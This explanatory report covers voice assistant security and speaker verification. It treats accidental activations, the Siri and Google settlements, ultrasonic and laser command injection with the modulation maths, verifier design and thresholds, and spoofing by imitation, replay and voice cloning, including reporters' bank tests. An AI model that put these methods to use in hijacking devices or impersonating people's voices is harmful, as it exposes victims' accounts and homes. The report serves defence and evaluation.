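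### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

In 2019 journalists reported that manufacturers' employees were listening to voice assistants' recordings to transcribe and label them. Many companies paused the practice. Owners of Apple devices sued Apple the same year, alleging that Siri had recorded private conversations after activating by mistake and that Apple had shared them with third parties, in breach of wiretap laws.

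Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over unintended Siri activations. Judge Jeffrey White gave final approval on 4 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025), and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued an amended approval on 22 September in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025). The settlement covers people in the United States who owned or bought a Siri device and whose confidential communications Apple obtained, or third parties received, through an unintended activation between 17 September 2014 and 31 December 2024. An appeal delayed the payments until it was dismissed on 25 November 2025, according to Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement*, which gave 23 January 2026 as the approximate payment date. The payment was about $8.02 per device,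 up to $40.10 for five, according to iDrop News's *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*.

Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a similar case. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the parties filed the settlement in San Jose in January 2026, subject to approval by Judge Beth Labson Freeman. Users had objected to advertisements they received after Google Assistant mistakenly detected its wake words and recorded their conversations. The complaint used the engineers' term for these errors, "false accepts". Google denies the claims, and TechRound noted that the court had not ruled on who was right.

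Neither settlement establishes how often the assistants recorded people by mistake or what the companies did with the audio. An individual owner would find it hard to prove either. When Schönherr and colleagues requested their own recordings in 2020, Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided them, but Apple only offered to delete them.

### Broadcasts and advertisements

A television can wake a smart speaker even when the detector makes no error. In four days of American newscasts, Schönherr and colleagues counted 62 activations by the wake word "Amazon", 49 referring to the company and 13 to fires in the rainforest. Only 12 activations came from sound-alikes. Better training would prevent those 12 but not the other 62, because the presenters did say the wake word.

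Anyone who makes an advertisement or a video can deliberately activate voice assistants and follow the wake word with a command of their choice. They can also disguise the wake word. In 2015 Vaidya and colleagues showed that a phone mistook "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google", and used this to send a text, call a number and open a website. Dubois and colleagues warn that someone could build such phrases from the patterns they found and put them in a commercial, where viewers would not recognise them as a wake word.

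Amazon tries to recognise broadcasts that contain the wake word so that its devices do not respond to them. For advertisements, it computes an acoustic fingerprint, a compact summary that identifies a particular piece of audio. The first-generation Echo stored 50 fingerprints and received about 40 new ones a week, mostly for current advertisements for Amazon's own products. The server checks audio against a longer list. Amazon cannot fingerprint live television in advance, so the server also checks whether many homes are sending the same sound at the same moment and, if they are, signals those devices to stop.

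This works well against an advertiser who wants to reach millions of homes at once. It gives much less protection against a video that people start at different times, or a sound played in one house, because neither produces a sudden peak. Schönherr and colleagues also saw the Echo match advertisements that were not in its database. They pointed out that because the Echo uploads its matches, Amazon could use them to work out what a household watches.

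### Ultrasound and light

Unlike a broadcast, ultrasound is too high for people to hear, at frequencies above 20,000 hertz. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that it can be used to give commands to voice assistants. According to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), the attack worked on Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Cortana and Samsung's and Huawei's assistants at the time.

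It works because a microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the pressure of the air. A better description includes a small squared term:

v(t) = a·p(t) + b·p(t)²

Here p is the pressure, v the resulting voltage, and b is much smaller than a. Suppose the attacker takes a recorded command m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f, so that p(t) = [1 + m(t)]·cos(2πft). Every part of this sound lies in the ultrasonic range. But squaring it gives

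p(t)² = ½[1 + m(t)]² + ½[1 + m(t)]²·cos(4πft)

The second part is at about twice the ultrasonic frequency, and the device's normal filtering removes it. The first part expands to ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)², which contains the command m(t) at its ordinary frequencies, with some distortion. The microphone produces this signal even though the command was never in the room at those frequencies, and the keyword spotter then processes it as it would speech.

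*Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) gives the longest distance in the DolphinAttack experiments as about 175 centimetres. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), by another team, reports high success rates at more than three metres from an Android phone and more than two from an Amazon Echo. An attacker would therefore need to be in the room or to place a device there. If a phone checks for its owner's voice, the wake phrase also has to pass that check, and DolphinAttack included a separate step intended to produce a wake phrase that would.

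Filtering the recording cannot solve the problem, because the recorded command has the same frequencies as speech. One remedy is a microphone that blocks ultrasound before the squared term can act on it, but this helps only new devices. Another uses the several microphones that most smart speakers already have. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels, so it leaves a different pattern of loudness across the microphones. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* describes a defence called EarArray that uses this difference to detect inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy and determine the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy.

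Attacks using light work from much further away. *Light Commands* (2020) describes aiming a laser at a device's microphone and varying the beam's brightness to match a recorded command. A microphone normally converts the movement of a thin membrane into a voltage. The changing light can produce a similar voltage by slightly heating the microphone's parts and acting on its electronics, so the device records a command even in a silent room. The attack succeeded at more than 100 metres and through clear glass windows, against products that used Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal.

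The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, so moving the speaker away from the window helps. A manufacturer could also cover the microphone opening with an opaque barrier that lets sound travel around it. Comparing the signals from several microphones could again help, because the voice of someone in the room reaches all of them, while a narrow beam may hit only one. Retraining the keyword spotter would do little against either attack, since the signal it receives contains the wake word.

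### What an activated assistant can do

The few seconds of conversation after an accidental activation rarely form a valid command, so the usual harm is that they are recorded. When an attacker supplies both the wake word and the command, the harm depends on what the owner has connected to the assistant. *Light Commands* describes how weaknesses in the assistants' security exposed connected locks and cars. An attacker can also make calls and send messages in the owner's name, as the "cocaine noodles" experiment showed, and can make purchases on an Alexa device with its default settings. In Follow Up Mode, a device can accept more than one request after a single false activation.

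Unwanted activation is even riskier when the assistant is an AI agent that carries out several steps in response to one request. "Order dinner for tonight" leaves the restaurant, the price and the address to the software. A confirmation therefore has to state the actual purchase and its price, because repeating the request would not tell the owner what they are agreeing to.

Asking for confirmation helps more against accidental activations than against attacks. If a television drama triggers a purchase and the assistant asks "Shall I buy it?", the dialogue is unlikely to include a "yes" at the right moment, so the purchase fails. But an attacker can add "yes" to the recording. A secret four-digit code protects much better against strangers, since a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. However, buyers say Alexa's code out loud, so guests and anyone with access to a recording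 of an earlier purchase can learn it.

Recognising the owner's voice also offers limited protection. Google's Voice Match can keep personal results from a stranger. However, on the smart speakers Schönherr and colleagues describe, a voice profile does not affect whether the device wakes, and a recording or a similar voice can fool the voice recognition. Phones are stricter, and *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* found that the speaker checks on Apple and Google devices made synthetic wake words less likely to succeed.

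Requiring confirmation on an unlocked phone protects against all of these attacks, because neither a sound nor a laser can press the button. That seems worth the trouble for unlocking a front door or making a large payment, but for setting a kitchen timer it would defeat the purpose of a device people bought to use hands-free. Inconvenience has kept people from using simpler protections too. In one study that Schönherr and colleagues cite, most participants did not use the mute button, partly because they could no longer operate the speaker without their hands.

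## How a speaker verification system accepts or rejects a voice

A speaker verifier does nearly the opposite of a keyword spotter. It should ignore which words somebody said and keep what is characteristic of their voice, which it does by comparing embeddings. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) describes an embedding network that researchers still use as a baseline, and most later systems follow the same steps.

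### From a recording to an embedding

The network receives 80 numbers for every 10 milliseconds of sound, derived from log-mel features. The system subtracts each feature's average over the recording, which removes much of the constant effect of the microphone or phone line on the sound.

Convolutional layers with 512 or 1,024 channels, depending on the version, then combine each frame with its neighbours. Each channel responds to some pattern in the sound. In the older x-vector network, the corresponding layers covered only 15 frames at a time, about a sixth of a second. ECAPA-TDNN also adjusts each channel according to its average over the whole recording. When Desplanques and colleagues removed this adjustment from the smaller version, the equal error rate rose from 1.01% to 1.27%, a larger increase than when they removed any other part.

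A five-second recording still has about 500 frames at this point, and a ten-second one has twice as many. To get a fixed number of values, the network averages over time. Let h(t, c) be the output of channel c at frame t. The network gives each frame a weight α(t, c), and the weights for each channel add up to 1. It then computes a weighted mean and standard deviation:

μ(c) = Σₜ α(t, c) · h(t, c)

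σ(c) = √( Σₜ α(t, c) · h(t, c)² − μ(c)² )

If all the weights were equal, the weighted mean and standard deviation would be the ordinary ones. Varying the weights allows silence to count for little. Each channel has its own weights, so one can give more weight to vowels and another to consonants. A final layer compresses the means and standard deviations into an embedding of 192 numbers.

At enrolment, the system stores this embedding. If the customer has made several recordings, it can store the average of their embeddings.

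### Comparing two embeddings

Most current systems compare an enrolled embedding a with a new embedding b by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₉₂b₁₉₂) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a score of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a score of 0. The score depends only on direction, so doubling every number in an embedding does not change it.

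Some recordings resemble almost everybody's. A muffled call may score 0.40 against most voices, so a score of 0.55 against the account holder means less than it would on a clear line. Score normalisation corrects for this by comparing both recordings with a cohort, a collection of other people's voices:

s′ = ½ · [ (s − μₑ)/σₑ + (s − μₜ)/σₜ ]

The raw score s compares the enrolled voice with the new recording. The enrolled voice's scores against the cohort have a mean of μₑ and a standard deviation of σₑ, and the new recording's scores have a mean of μₜ and a standard deviation of σₜ. The normalised score is the average of (s − μₑ)/σₑ and (s − μₜ)/σₜ. If s is 0.55, μₑ is 0.25 and both standard deviations are 0.10, a clear call with μₜ = 0.15 gets a normalised score of 3.5, and a muffled call with μₜ = 0.40 gets 2.25. The adaptive version that Desplanques and colleagues used computes the cohort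 averages from only the most similar voices.

Normalisation does not always help. Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025) found in *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* that it was ineffective on phone calls and video soundtracks, where calibrating the scores separately for each recording condition worked better.

### How the network learns to separate voices

Nobody tells the network which features of a voice matter. Desplanques and colleagues trained theirs to name the speaker of each recording from a list of 5,994 people. During training, the network learns one direction for each person along with everything else. Let θⱼ be the angle between a recording's embedding and person j's direction, and let y be the person who actually spoke. The training loss, which the network tries to make small, is

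L = −ln( A / (A + B) )

where A = exp(k · cos(θ_y + m)) and B is the sum of exp(k · cos θⱼ) over everyone else on the list. The scale k was 30. The margin m was 0.2 radians, about 11.5 degrees, and it makes the task deliberately harder by treating the embedding as if it were that much further from the right person.

Suppose a recording lies 40 degrees from its speaker's direction and 60 degrees from the nearest other person's, with everyone else far away. Without the margin, the loss would be about 0.0003, and training on this recording would barely change the network. With the margin, the loss is about 0.025, roughly 70 times higher. Training therefore continues to pull each person's recordings together and push different people's apart even after the network identifies the speakers correctly.

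After training, developers discard the list and its directions and keep the embeddings, so the system can enrol people whose voices were not in the training data. Many developers add a final round of training with a larger margin and longer recordings. In *ReDimNet2+* (2026), this round alone cut a public network's equal error rate from 1.60% to 0.44%. Training on more varied speech before this round lowered it to 0.35%.

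### From x-vectors to self-supervised networks

Researchers usually test speaker verification systems on VoxCeleb, a public collection of celebrities' speech from online videos. It has an original test list and a hard one, which only compares people of the same gender and nationality. X-vectors, introduced in 2018, established the pattern of processing audio frames through several layers, averaging the results over time and producing a fixed-length embedding. ECAPA-TDNN kept this pattern and improved each part. *ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026) describes a compact design that alternates between treating sound as a sequence and as a two-dimensional image.

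The other recent approach starts from a self-supervised network, which has learned from unlabelled speech, for instance by filling in hidden parts. One such network, w2v-BERT 2.0, learned from 4.5 million hours of speech in 143 languages. Li, Cheng and Li then trained it to tell speakers apart and obtained the lowest error rates in this table (*Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, 2025).

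| Network | Parameters | Original list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended x-vector, large | 20.4 million | 1.26% | 2.35% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, large | 14.7 million | 0.87% | 2.12% |
| WavLM Large (self-supervised) with ECAPA-TDNN | 326 million | 0.38% | 0.99% |
| ReDimNet2-B6 | 12.3 million | 0.29% | 0.99% |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 (self-supervised) | 586 million | 0.12% | 0.55% |

Some of the improvement in the last row comes from extra training data, because that network also trained on VoxBlink2, a collection with over 100,000 speakers. A conventional network trained on the same extra data reached an error rate of 0.17%, while w2v-BERT 2.0 reached 0.18% without it. Size matters less than it appears from the table. When Li and colleagues removed about 80% of the large network's parameters, its error rate rose only from 0.14% to 0.18%, both measured before score calibration.

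Differences this small may also be partly due to chance. Yakovlev and Okhotnikov trained their largest network several times and got an average of 0.32%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, so the 0.29% in the table comes from one of the better runs.

### A fixed phrase or any words, once or throughout a call

When an iPhone owner sets up "Hey Siri", they say the phrase a few times, and the phone makes a reference from those recordings. Later, the keyword detector finds where the phrase begins and ends in new audio, and the speaker model compares that segment with the reference. Using the same phrase makes the comparison easier, because any difference is unlikely to come from the words.

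The phone needs this help because the phrase lasts only about a second. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public networks on clips of different lengths. On VoxCeleb speech, the average equal error rate was 4.7% for three-second clips and 31.2% for half-second clips. On a Chinese collection, the rates were 15.6% and 36.1% respectively. A short clip contains only a few speech sounds, which may differ from those in the enrolment recording.

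A text-independent check has to cope with that, but it can usually wait for more speech. A caller who explains a problem to an agent easily provides 30 seconds. More enrolment speech seems to help less. In *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) found that some systems did better with three 10-second enrolment recordings than with three 60-second ones. Another drawback of a fixed phrase is that an impostor knows exactly which words to record.

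Lloyds checks the passphrase once, at the start of the call, so it would not detect the customer handing the phone to somebody else afterwards. A system that listens throughout the call could detect this, but it has to make many decisions. Suppose it judges each ten seconds of a ten-minute call separately and wrongly rejects the customer 1% of the time. If the errors were independent, 45% of genuine calls would contain at least one rejection (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Combining the scores of several stretches before deciding works better. Averaging reduces random variation from one stretch to the next, but it does not remove effects that last the whole call, such as those of a bad line or a sore throat.

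### What a strict threshold costs

A system with an equal error rate of 1% accepts one stranger in 100, which is probably too many for a bank. US federal guidelines for biometric checks set a limit of one false accept in 10,000. Tightening the system to meet that limit would make it reject more of the bank's real customers, and the equal error rate doesn't show how many.

Suppose that strangers' scores and the customer's scores both follow normal curves of equal width. Measure scores in standard deviations from the strangers' average. At the equal error rate, 1% of each curve lies on the wrong side of the threshold, which puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations from both averages. The averages are therefore 4.65 apart. Only one stranger in 10,000 scores above 3.72. The share of the customer's own calls that fall below this threshold is

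Φ(3.72 − 4.65) = Φ(−0.93) ≈ 17.5%

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z. Other thresholds give these results:

| False accepts | Threshold | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 5.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 17.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 34.9% |

So reducing false accepts 100-fold makes the system reject customers about 17 times as often. The result depends heavily on the equal error rate. At 0.12%, the best VoxCeleb figure, the same calculation gives under 1% false rejects at one false accept in 10,000. At 10%, it gives 88%, which would make the system useless.

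Real scores may not follow normal curves, especially far from the average, where a few strangers may sound very much like the customer. A bank should therefore measure the false accept rate at its chosen threshold rather than derive it from the equal error rate. As with wake words, this takes a lot of data. At a false accept rate of one in 10,000, even 100,000 comparisons between strangers would produce only about ten false accepts.

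Allowing repeated attempts raises the chance that the system accepts a stranger. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three attempts, a stranger's chance is about 0.03% if p is one in 10,000 and about 3% if p is one in 100. Retrying also helps the customer, whose chance of failing three times in a row at the stricter threshold would be 0.175³, or about 0.5%, if the attempts were independent. In practice the chance is higher, because whatever spoiled the first attempt often spoils the next.

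Locking an account after three failures limits the risk to that account but does little against someone who tries many accounts once each. With 10,000 accounts and a false accept rate of one in 10,000, the chance of getting into at least one is 63%.

All of these false accept rates, and every VoxCeleb figure above, assume zero-effort impostors, so they do not cover a recording or a good clone of the customer. If such a copy scored as the customer does, the threshold that admits one stranger in 10,000 would admit the copy 82.5% of the time. Raising the threshold would reject the customer as often as the copy. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the best current systems remain vulnerable to synthetic speech and to small, deliberately computed changes in a recording.

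### Phone calls, noise and changes in the voice

Speaker verification systems make more errors on recordings harder than VoxCeleb's, even when the impostors are ordinary strangers. Shangguan and colleagues tested 18 networks on 9.15 million comparisons in 11 kinds of conditions. The best, a version of w2v-BERT 2.0, had an average equal error rate of 9.96%, though its developers report 0.14% on VoxCeleb's original test list. For the strongest networks, the rate was 20 to 22% on tests of accent and dialect and 26 to 27% when the genre of the recording changed. These tests used plain cosine scores without normalisation or calibration, so a system tuned to one bank's calls should do better.

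The best and worst results both came from self-supervised networks. Two older self-supervised networks averaged more than 25%, worse than the x-vector network's 23.35%. Learning from a huge amount of unlabelled speech evidently doesn't help much unless the later training on speakers is also good.

According to Greenberg's *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations* (2024), the first evaluation, in 1996, involved 10 systems and 4,000 comparisons, while recent ones typically involve hundreds of systems and millions of comparisons. The 2024 test mixed phone calls with audio from video, in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, report that one network had an equal error rate of 0.76% on VoxCeleb but 8.06% on this test, even after further training on phone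 speech. Their best single network reached 6.47%, after they lengthened the recordings used in that further training from 10 to 40 seconds. An earlier ReDimNet, from the family that does well on VoxCeleb, had 14.33%, while a conventional network trained on the same data had 10.18%.

Phone compression probably explains only a small part of the gap. *SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) and *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) are benchmarks that change one condition at a time. The noise and distance figures below are for the original ReDimNet, and the other figures are averages over several networks.

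| What changes | Equal error rate before | After | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint everyday noise (speech about 300 times as powerful) | 4.7% | 6.0% | Baali and colleagues |
| Loud everyday noise (speech about 3 times as powerful) | 4.7% | 25.0% | Baali and colleagues |
| Other people talking just as loudly as that noise | 4.7% | 39.0% | Baali and colleagues |
| Distant microphone instead of a close one, women in meetings | 12.1% | 35.0% | Baali and colleagues |
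| Landline compression (G.711) | 10.8% | 11.7% | Kamel and colleagues, *InterBias-SV* |
| Older mobile compression (GSM) | 10.8% | 12.7% | Kamel and colleagues, *InterBias-SV* |
| Fearful voice after enrolment in a neutral one | 8.3% | 25.6% | Kamel and colleagues, *InterBias-SV* |

The increases are more informative than the absolute rates, because the *InterBias-SV* averages include five networks that were not trained to distinguish speakers. The *InterBias-SV* developers also have not verified that the recordings matched across conditions. *SVeritas* reports its own compression results, but they match to the hundredth of a percentage point for three very different methods. This looks like a processing error, so the results are not evidence that compression is harmless.

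Background voices cause more errors than other noise because they contain the kind of information that the network extracts. The result for fear matters for banks because a customer whose card has just been stolen may not sound as they did at enrolment. The errors come partly from the mismatch between the two recordings and partly from the fearful speech itself, since the error rate was 19.1% even when both recordings were fearful.

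The effect of illness is harder to measure, but whispering gives a rough idea of what severe laryngitis might do. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) compares normal enrolment recordings with whispered tests. A strong network's equal error rate was 6.77%, and special training reduced it to 5.27%. When both recordings were in a normal voice, several similar networks had rates below 0.5%. A cold usually leaves the vocal cords working, so it should raise the error rate less than whispering does.

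Voices also change with age. *Cross-Age Speaker Verification* (2022) found that errors rise as the years between two recordings increase, and that an age gap raises errors more than restricting the test to strangers of the same gender and nationality. Training on different collections of speech gave two networks of the same basic design error rates of 3.6% and 12.3% in Shangguan and colleagues' ageing tests. A bank can also update the reference after each accepted call to keep up with changes in the customer's voice, but one false accept could then add an impostor's voice to it.

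Another mismatch arises when a speaker enrols in one language and is tested in another. For a 2026 competition on this problem, *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026) describes an attempt to train a network so that its embeddings would not reveal the language. This training made the results more even across languages but raised the overall equal error rate to 4.39%. Removing information about the language apparently also removed some information about the speaker.

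### Differences between groups of people

Baali and colleagues also compared error rates by age, gender and ethnicity. On Common Voice, a collection that volunteers record on their own devices, ReDimNet's equal error rate was 13.8% for teenage girls and 4.5% for teenage boys. For people in their forties, it was 2.5% for women and 1.8% for men. Among people over 70, men had the higher rate, at 8.9% compared with 1.6% for women, though that group included only 17 women.

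In a separate set of studio recordings, all six networks had higher error rates for Black women than for white women. ReDimNet's were 2.3% for Black women and 1.4% for white women. Baali and colleagues call the difference highly significant, but their test treats the networks, rather than the speakers, as the sample. The result shows that the difference is consistent across networks for these 13 Black and 40 white women, but it is little evidence about Black and white women in general. Among men, five of the six networks had lower error rates for Black speakers, but the recordings included only five Black men.

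Equal error rates for each group, even if reliable, would not show whether a bank treats its customers equally. Each rate is calculated at that group's own threshold, while a bank normally uses one threshold for everybody. Suppose the 1% system above is set to one false accept in 10,000 impostor attempts, and all scores in one group, genuine and impostor, are half a standard deviation higher. The group's equal error rate is still 1%. But at the bank's threshold, the system accepts impostors from the same group in 6.4 of every 10,000 attempts, while false rejects fall from 17.5% to 7.6%. The service would be more convenient for customers in that group than for others, but their accounts would be about six times as exposed.

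## Recorded, imitated and cloned voices

A speaker verifier measures how closely a voice resembles the customer's, so it will accept anyone who can produce a close enough match. In a spoofing attack, someone does this deliberately by imitating the customer's voice, replaying a recording of it, or using voice conversion or text-to-speech cloning. These four methods differ mainly in what the attacker needs and whether the attacker can choose the words.

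### Human imitation

Imitation requires someone who already sounds like the victim or can learn to. In 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons opened an HSBC account and enrolled in the bank's voice ID service, which asked callers for their account details and date of birth and then for the phrase "My voice is my password". His non-identical twin, Joe, phoned and mimicked him. The system rejected Joe seven times and accepted him on the eighth attempt. Joe could then see balances and recent transactions, and the bank offered to let him move money between accounts, but he could not withdraw any.

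An embedding reflects the speaker's vocal tract shape, accent and speaking habits. Brothers may share all of these, and a mimic can copy some of them. The threshold also has to allow for day-to-day variation in the customer's voice, and a close relative's voice may fall within that allowance.

Repeated attempts probably helped Joe as much as the family resemblance did. One success in eight attempts suggests, very roughly, a 1 in 8 chance each time. At that rate, he would have a 33% chance of getting in within three attempts and a 93% chance within 20. HSBC's system still offered a BBC researcher another try after she or he had deliberately failed 20 times in 12 minutes. Locking voice access after two or three failures would remove much of the danger. HSBC replied that twins have similar voiceprints, that voice ID had significantly reduced fraud and was more secure than PINs and passwords,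 and that it would review the system's sensitivity.

Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) note in *Hello, It's Me* that skilled voice actors can reliably fool speaker verifiers, but that each attack depends on the actor's talent. Imitation therefore threatens particular people more than a bank's customers in general.

### Replay

A replay attack needs a recording of the victim saying the right words. According to Kamel and colleagues, the first documented attack on voice authentication, in the 1990s, was a replay attack. The verifier accepts the recording because it contains the victim's real voice. Playing it through a loudspeaker into a second microphone alters the sound a little, but the verifier already has to tolerate differences between microphones.

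A fixed passphrase makes replay easy, since one recording of the customer's call to the bank will work on every later call. Asking for different words each time makes replay much harder, provided the system checks the words as well as the voice. If the bank asks for six random digits, a recording of an earlier call has a one in a million chance of containing the right sequence. Random digits protect less well against an attacker who can join together recordings of the victim saying all ten digits. When Wenger and colleagues tested the messaging app WeChat, its voice login used an eight-digit number that never changed, so it worked as a fixed passphrase.

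A text-independent verifier accepts a recording of any sentence. If the verifier runs in the background of a conversation with an agent, however, the recording also has to contain answers to the agent's questions.

### Voice conversion and text-to-speech cloning

Voice conversion makes the attacker's speech sound like the victim's while keeping the words. Text-to-speech cloning produces the victim's voice from typed text. *De-AntiFake* (2025) explains that both methods combine the content with an embedding of the target speaker to produce a table of sound energies, much like log-mel features. Another network turns the table into a waveform.

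An attacker using text-to-speech or voice conversion needs only a sample of the victim's speech, which need not contain the words the bank will ask for. Asking for random words therefore does not help, because both methods can produce any words. A short time limit would hinder an attacker who has to type the words, but not one who uses live voice conversion.

In the tests described below, verifiers accepted converted speech less often than cloned text-to-speech, probably because converted speech keeps some of the attacker's rhythm and intonation, whereas text-to-speech contains no second speaker. But the gap has narrowed, and the same defences apply to both. The bank can add a countermeasure, a separate classifier that decides whether speech is genuine or spoofed, or it can require something besides a voice, such as a PIN.

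### Why cloning is the hardest case

Developers train a cloning system to reproduce a person's speech from an embedding of that person's voice. The better it does this, the closer the cloned speech's embedding is to the original. A bank's verifier uses a different embedding network, but both networks are trained to tell speakers apart, so they respond to many of the same features. Better cloning therefore tends to raise the cosine score that the verifier uses to decide whether to accept the speaker.

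Wenger and colleagues suspected this effect when Resemblyzer, an open-source verifier, accepted every clone they made of speakers from one collection of audiobooks. They thought this was probably because Resemblyzer and the cloning system's speaker network were trained with the same loss. Microsoft's Azure verifier accepted 21.5% of clones of speakers from the same collection.

More accurate verifiers have stopped crude clones. In 2015, researchers used an older, statistical kind of speech synthesis to fool a verifier of that era more than 98% of the time. When Wenger and colleagues repeated the attack, the old software still accepted at least 90% of the fakes, but Azure accepted only 2% to 11% and Resemblyzer none. Cloning based on neural networks reproduces many of the details that the older synthesis missed. A verifier that measures a voice more finely can catch a clone that gets those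 details wrong, but it can't use them to reject a clone that gets them right.

A stricter threshold has the same limitation. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the numbers defining one of a speech synthesiser's built-in voices until the output resembles a target speaker. The verifier in the test had an equal error rate of 1.0%. At the threshold that gives this rate, it accepted 1.4% of the unadjusted voices, about the same as for ordinary strangers, and 51.7% of the adjusted ones. At a looser threshold that allowed 5% false accepts, it accepted 89.1% of the adjusted voices.

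These imitations evidently scored close to the threshold, so a stricter one should stop most of them. If the scores of strangers and imitations both followed normal curves, a threshold that admits one stranger in 10,000 would admit only about 1% of the imitations, though this is an extrapolation. A threshold that strict can also reject many of the customer's own calls. In another study, clones made from much more speech got past an equally strict threshold.

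### What verifiers accepted in controlled tests

That study was *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They cloned the voices of 25 men and 25 women who spoke Mandarin, using 20 minutes of speech from each. They then played the clones to an ECAPA-TDNN verifier set to accept one stranger in 10,000. It accepted between 43.1% and 82.7% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. The table compares these results with those of Wenger and colleagues. Where it gives two figures for one of their tests, each is for a different collection of speakers.

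| Study | Type of clone | Victim's speech | Verifier | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | Text-to-speech | 30–120 seconds | Resemblyzer | 50.5% and 100% |
| Wenger and colleagues | Voice conversion | 30–120 seconds | Resemblyzer | 8.0% and 0% |
| Wenger and colleagues | Text-to-speech | 30–120 seconds | Microsoft Azure | 29.5% and 21.5% |
| Wenger and colleagues | Voice conversion | 30–120 seconds | Microsoft Azure | 14.5% and 0% |
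| Wenger and colleagues | Text-to-speech | 20 sentences | WeChat login | about 22% |
| Wenger and colleagues | Text-to-speech | 20 sentences | Alexa voice profiles | 62.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Text-to-speech, two systems | 1,200 seconds | ECAPA-TDNN | 56.2% and 82.7% |
| Hong and colleagues | Voice conversion | 1,200 seconds | ECAPA-TDNN | 43.1% |

The thresholds differ too much for the rows to show a trend over time. Wenger and colleagues set Resemblyzer to its equal error rate, while Hong and colleagues used a stricter setting. The clones in the 2026 study had an average cosine score of 0.56 to 0.68, depending on the cloning system. Two recordings of the same person typically score 0.6 to 0.8. Hong and colleagues describe the verifier as commercial in their abstract, but they trained it themselves on VoxCeleb. The results are strong evidence about a widely used design but weaker evidence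 about any particular bank, which may have other checks.

The WeChat and Alexa results come from 14 volunteers who played clones of their own voices through a loudspeaker. Wenger and colleagues report a 64% success rate for WeChat, which is the share of volunteers whose clones it accepted at least once. On average, WeChat accepted 1.33 of each volunteer's six clips, or about 22%. The Alexa figure may overstate the effect of cloning, because in a few tests Alexa also gave personal data to somebody speaking in an entirely different voice.

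An attacker may not need much speech. In the 2021 tests, success stopped rising before the attacker had ten short samples. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that clones based on one sentence, on 16 sentences and on everything a speaker had recorded all scored above 0.70 on a speaker verifier. These scores suggest that one sentence can be enough for a close match, but they don't show how often clones would be accepted, because thresholds differ between verifiers. Many recent systems need only a few seconds of speech, according to their developers, and can even copy some of the room acoustics in the sample. *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification* (2025) examines whether clones are now close enough to the original to help a verifier that has only a very short recording of the real speaker.

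In 2021, the quality of the recordings used to clone a voice mattered more than their length. When Wenger and colleagues added noise to the victim's recordings, Azure and Resemblyzer rejected every clone, even at the lowest noise level. Cloning has improved, so a noisy recording may no longer protect the speaker.

Some people's voices were also easier to clone than others'. In one collection, Azure accepted 47.3% of clones of women and 7.8% of clones of men. It accepted 15.0% of clones of native English speakers and 7.5% of clones of other speakers, perhaps because the cloning system was trained mostly on native speakers and reproduced other accents poorly. These differences may not hold for newer systems, but they show that an average acceptance rate can hide a much higher risk for some customers.

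### Journalists' tests of live services

Reporters have tested cloned voices on their own accounts. Vice's *How I broke into a bank account with an AI generated voice* describes a journalist's 2023 test on an account at Lloyds Bank, using a clone made from about five minutes of speech. Lloyds' system rejected the clone several times before accepting an improved version. The journalist also had to give a date of birth, and could then see the account's balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

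Lloyds replied that Voice ID was optional, gave better protection than traditional security questions and had significantly reduced telephone banking fraud. It said it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices and had not seen anyone use one to defraud its customers.

The same year, a Guardian Australia journalist used a voice clone made from four minutes of audio to get into his own account at Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. The Australian Taxation Office used the same verifier, from Microsoft-owned Nuance.

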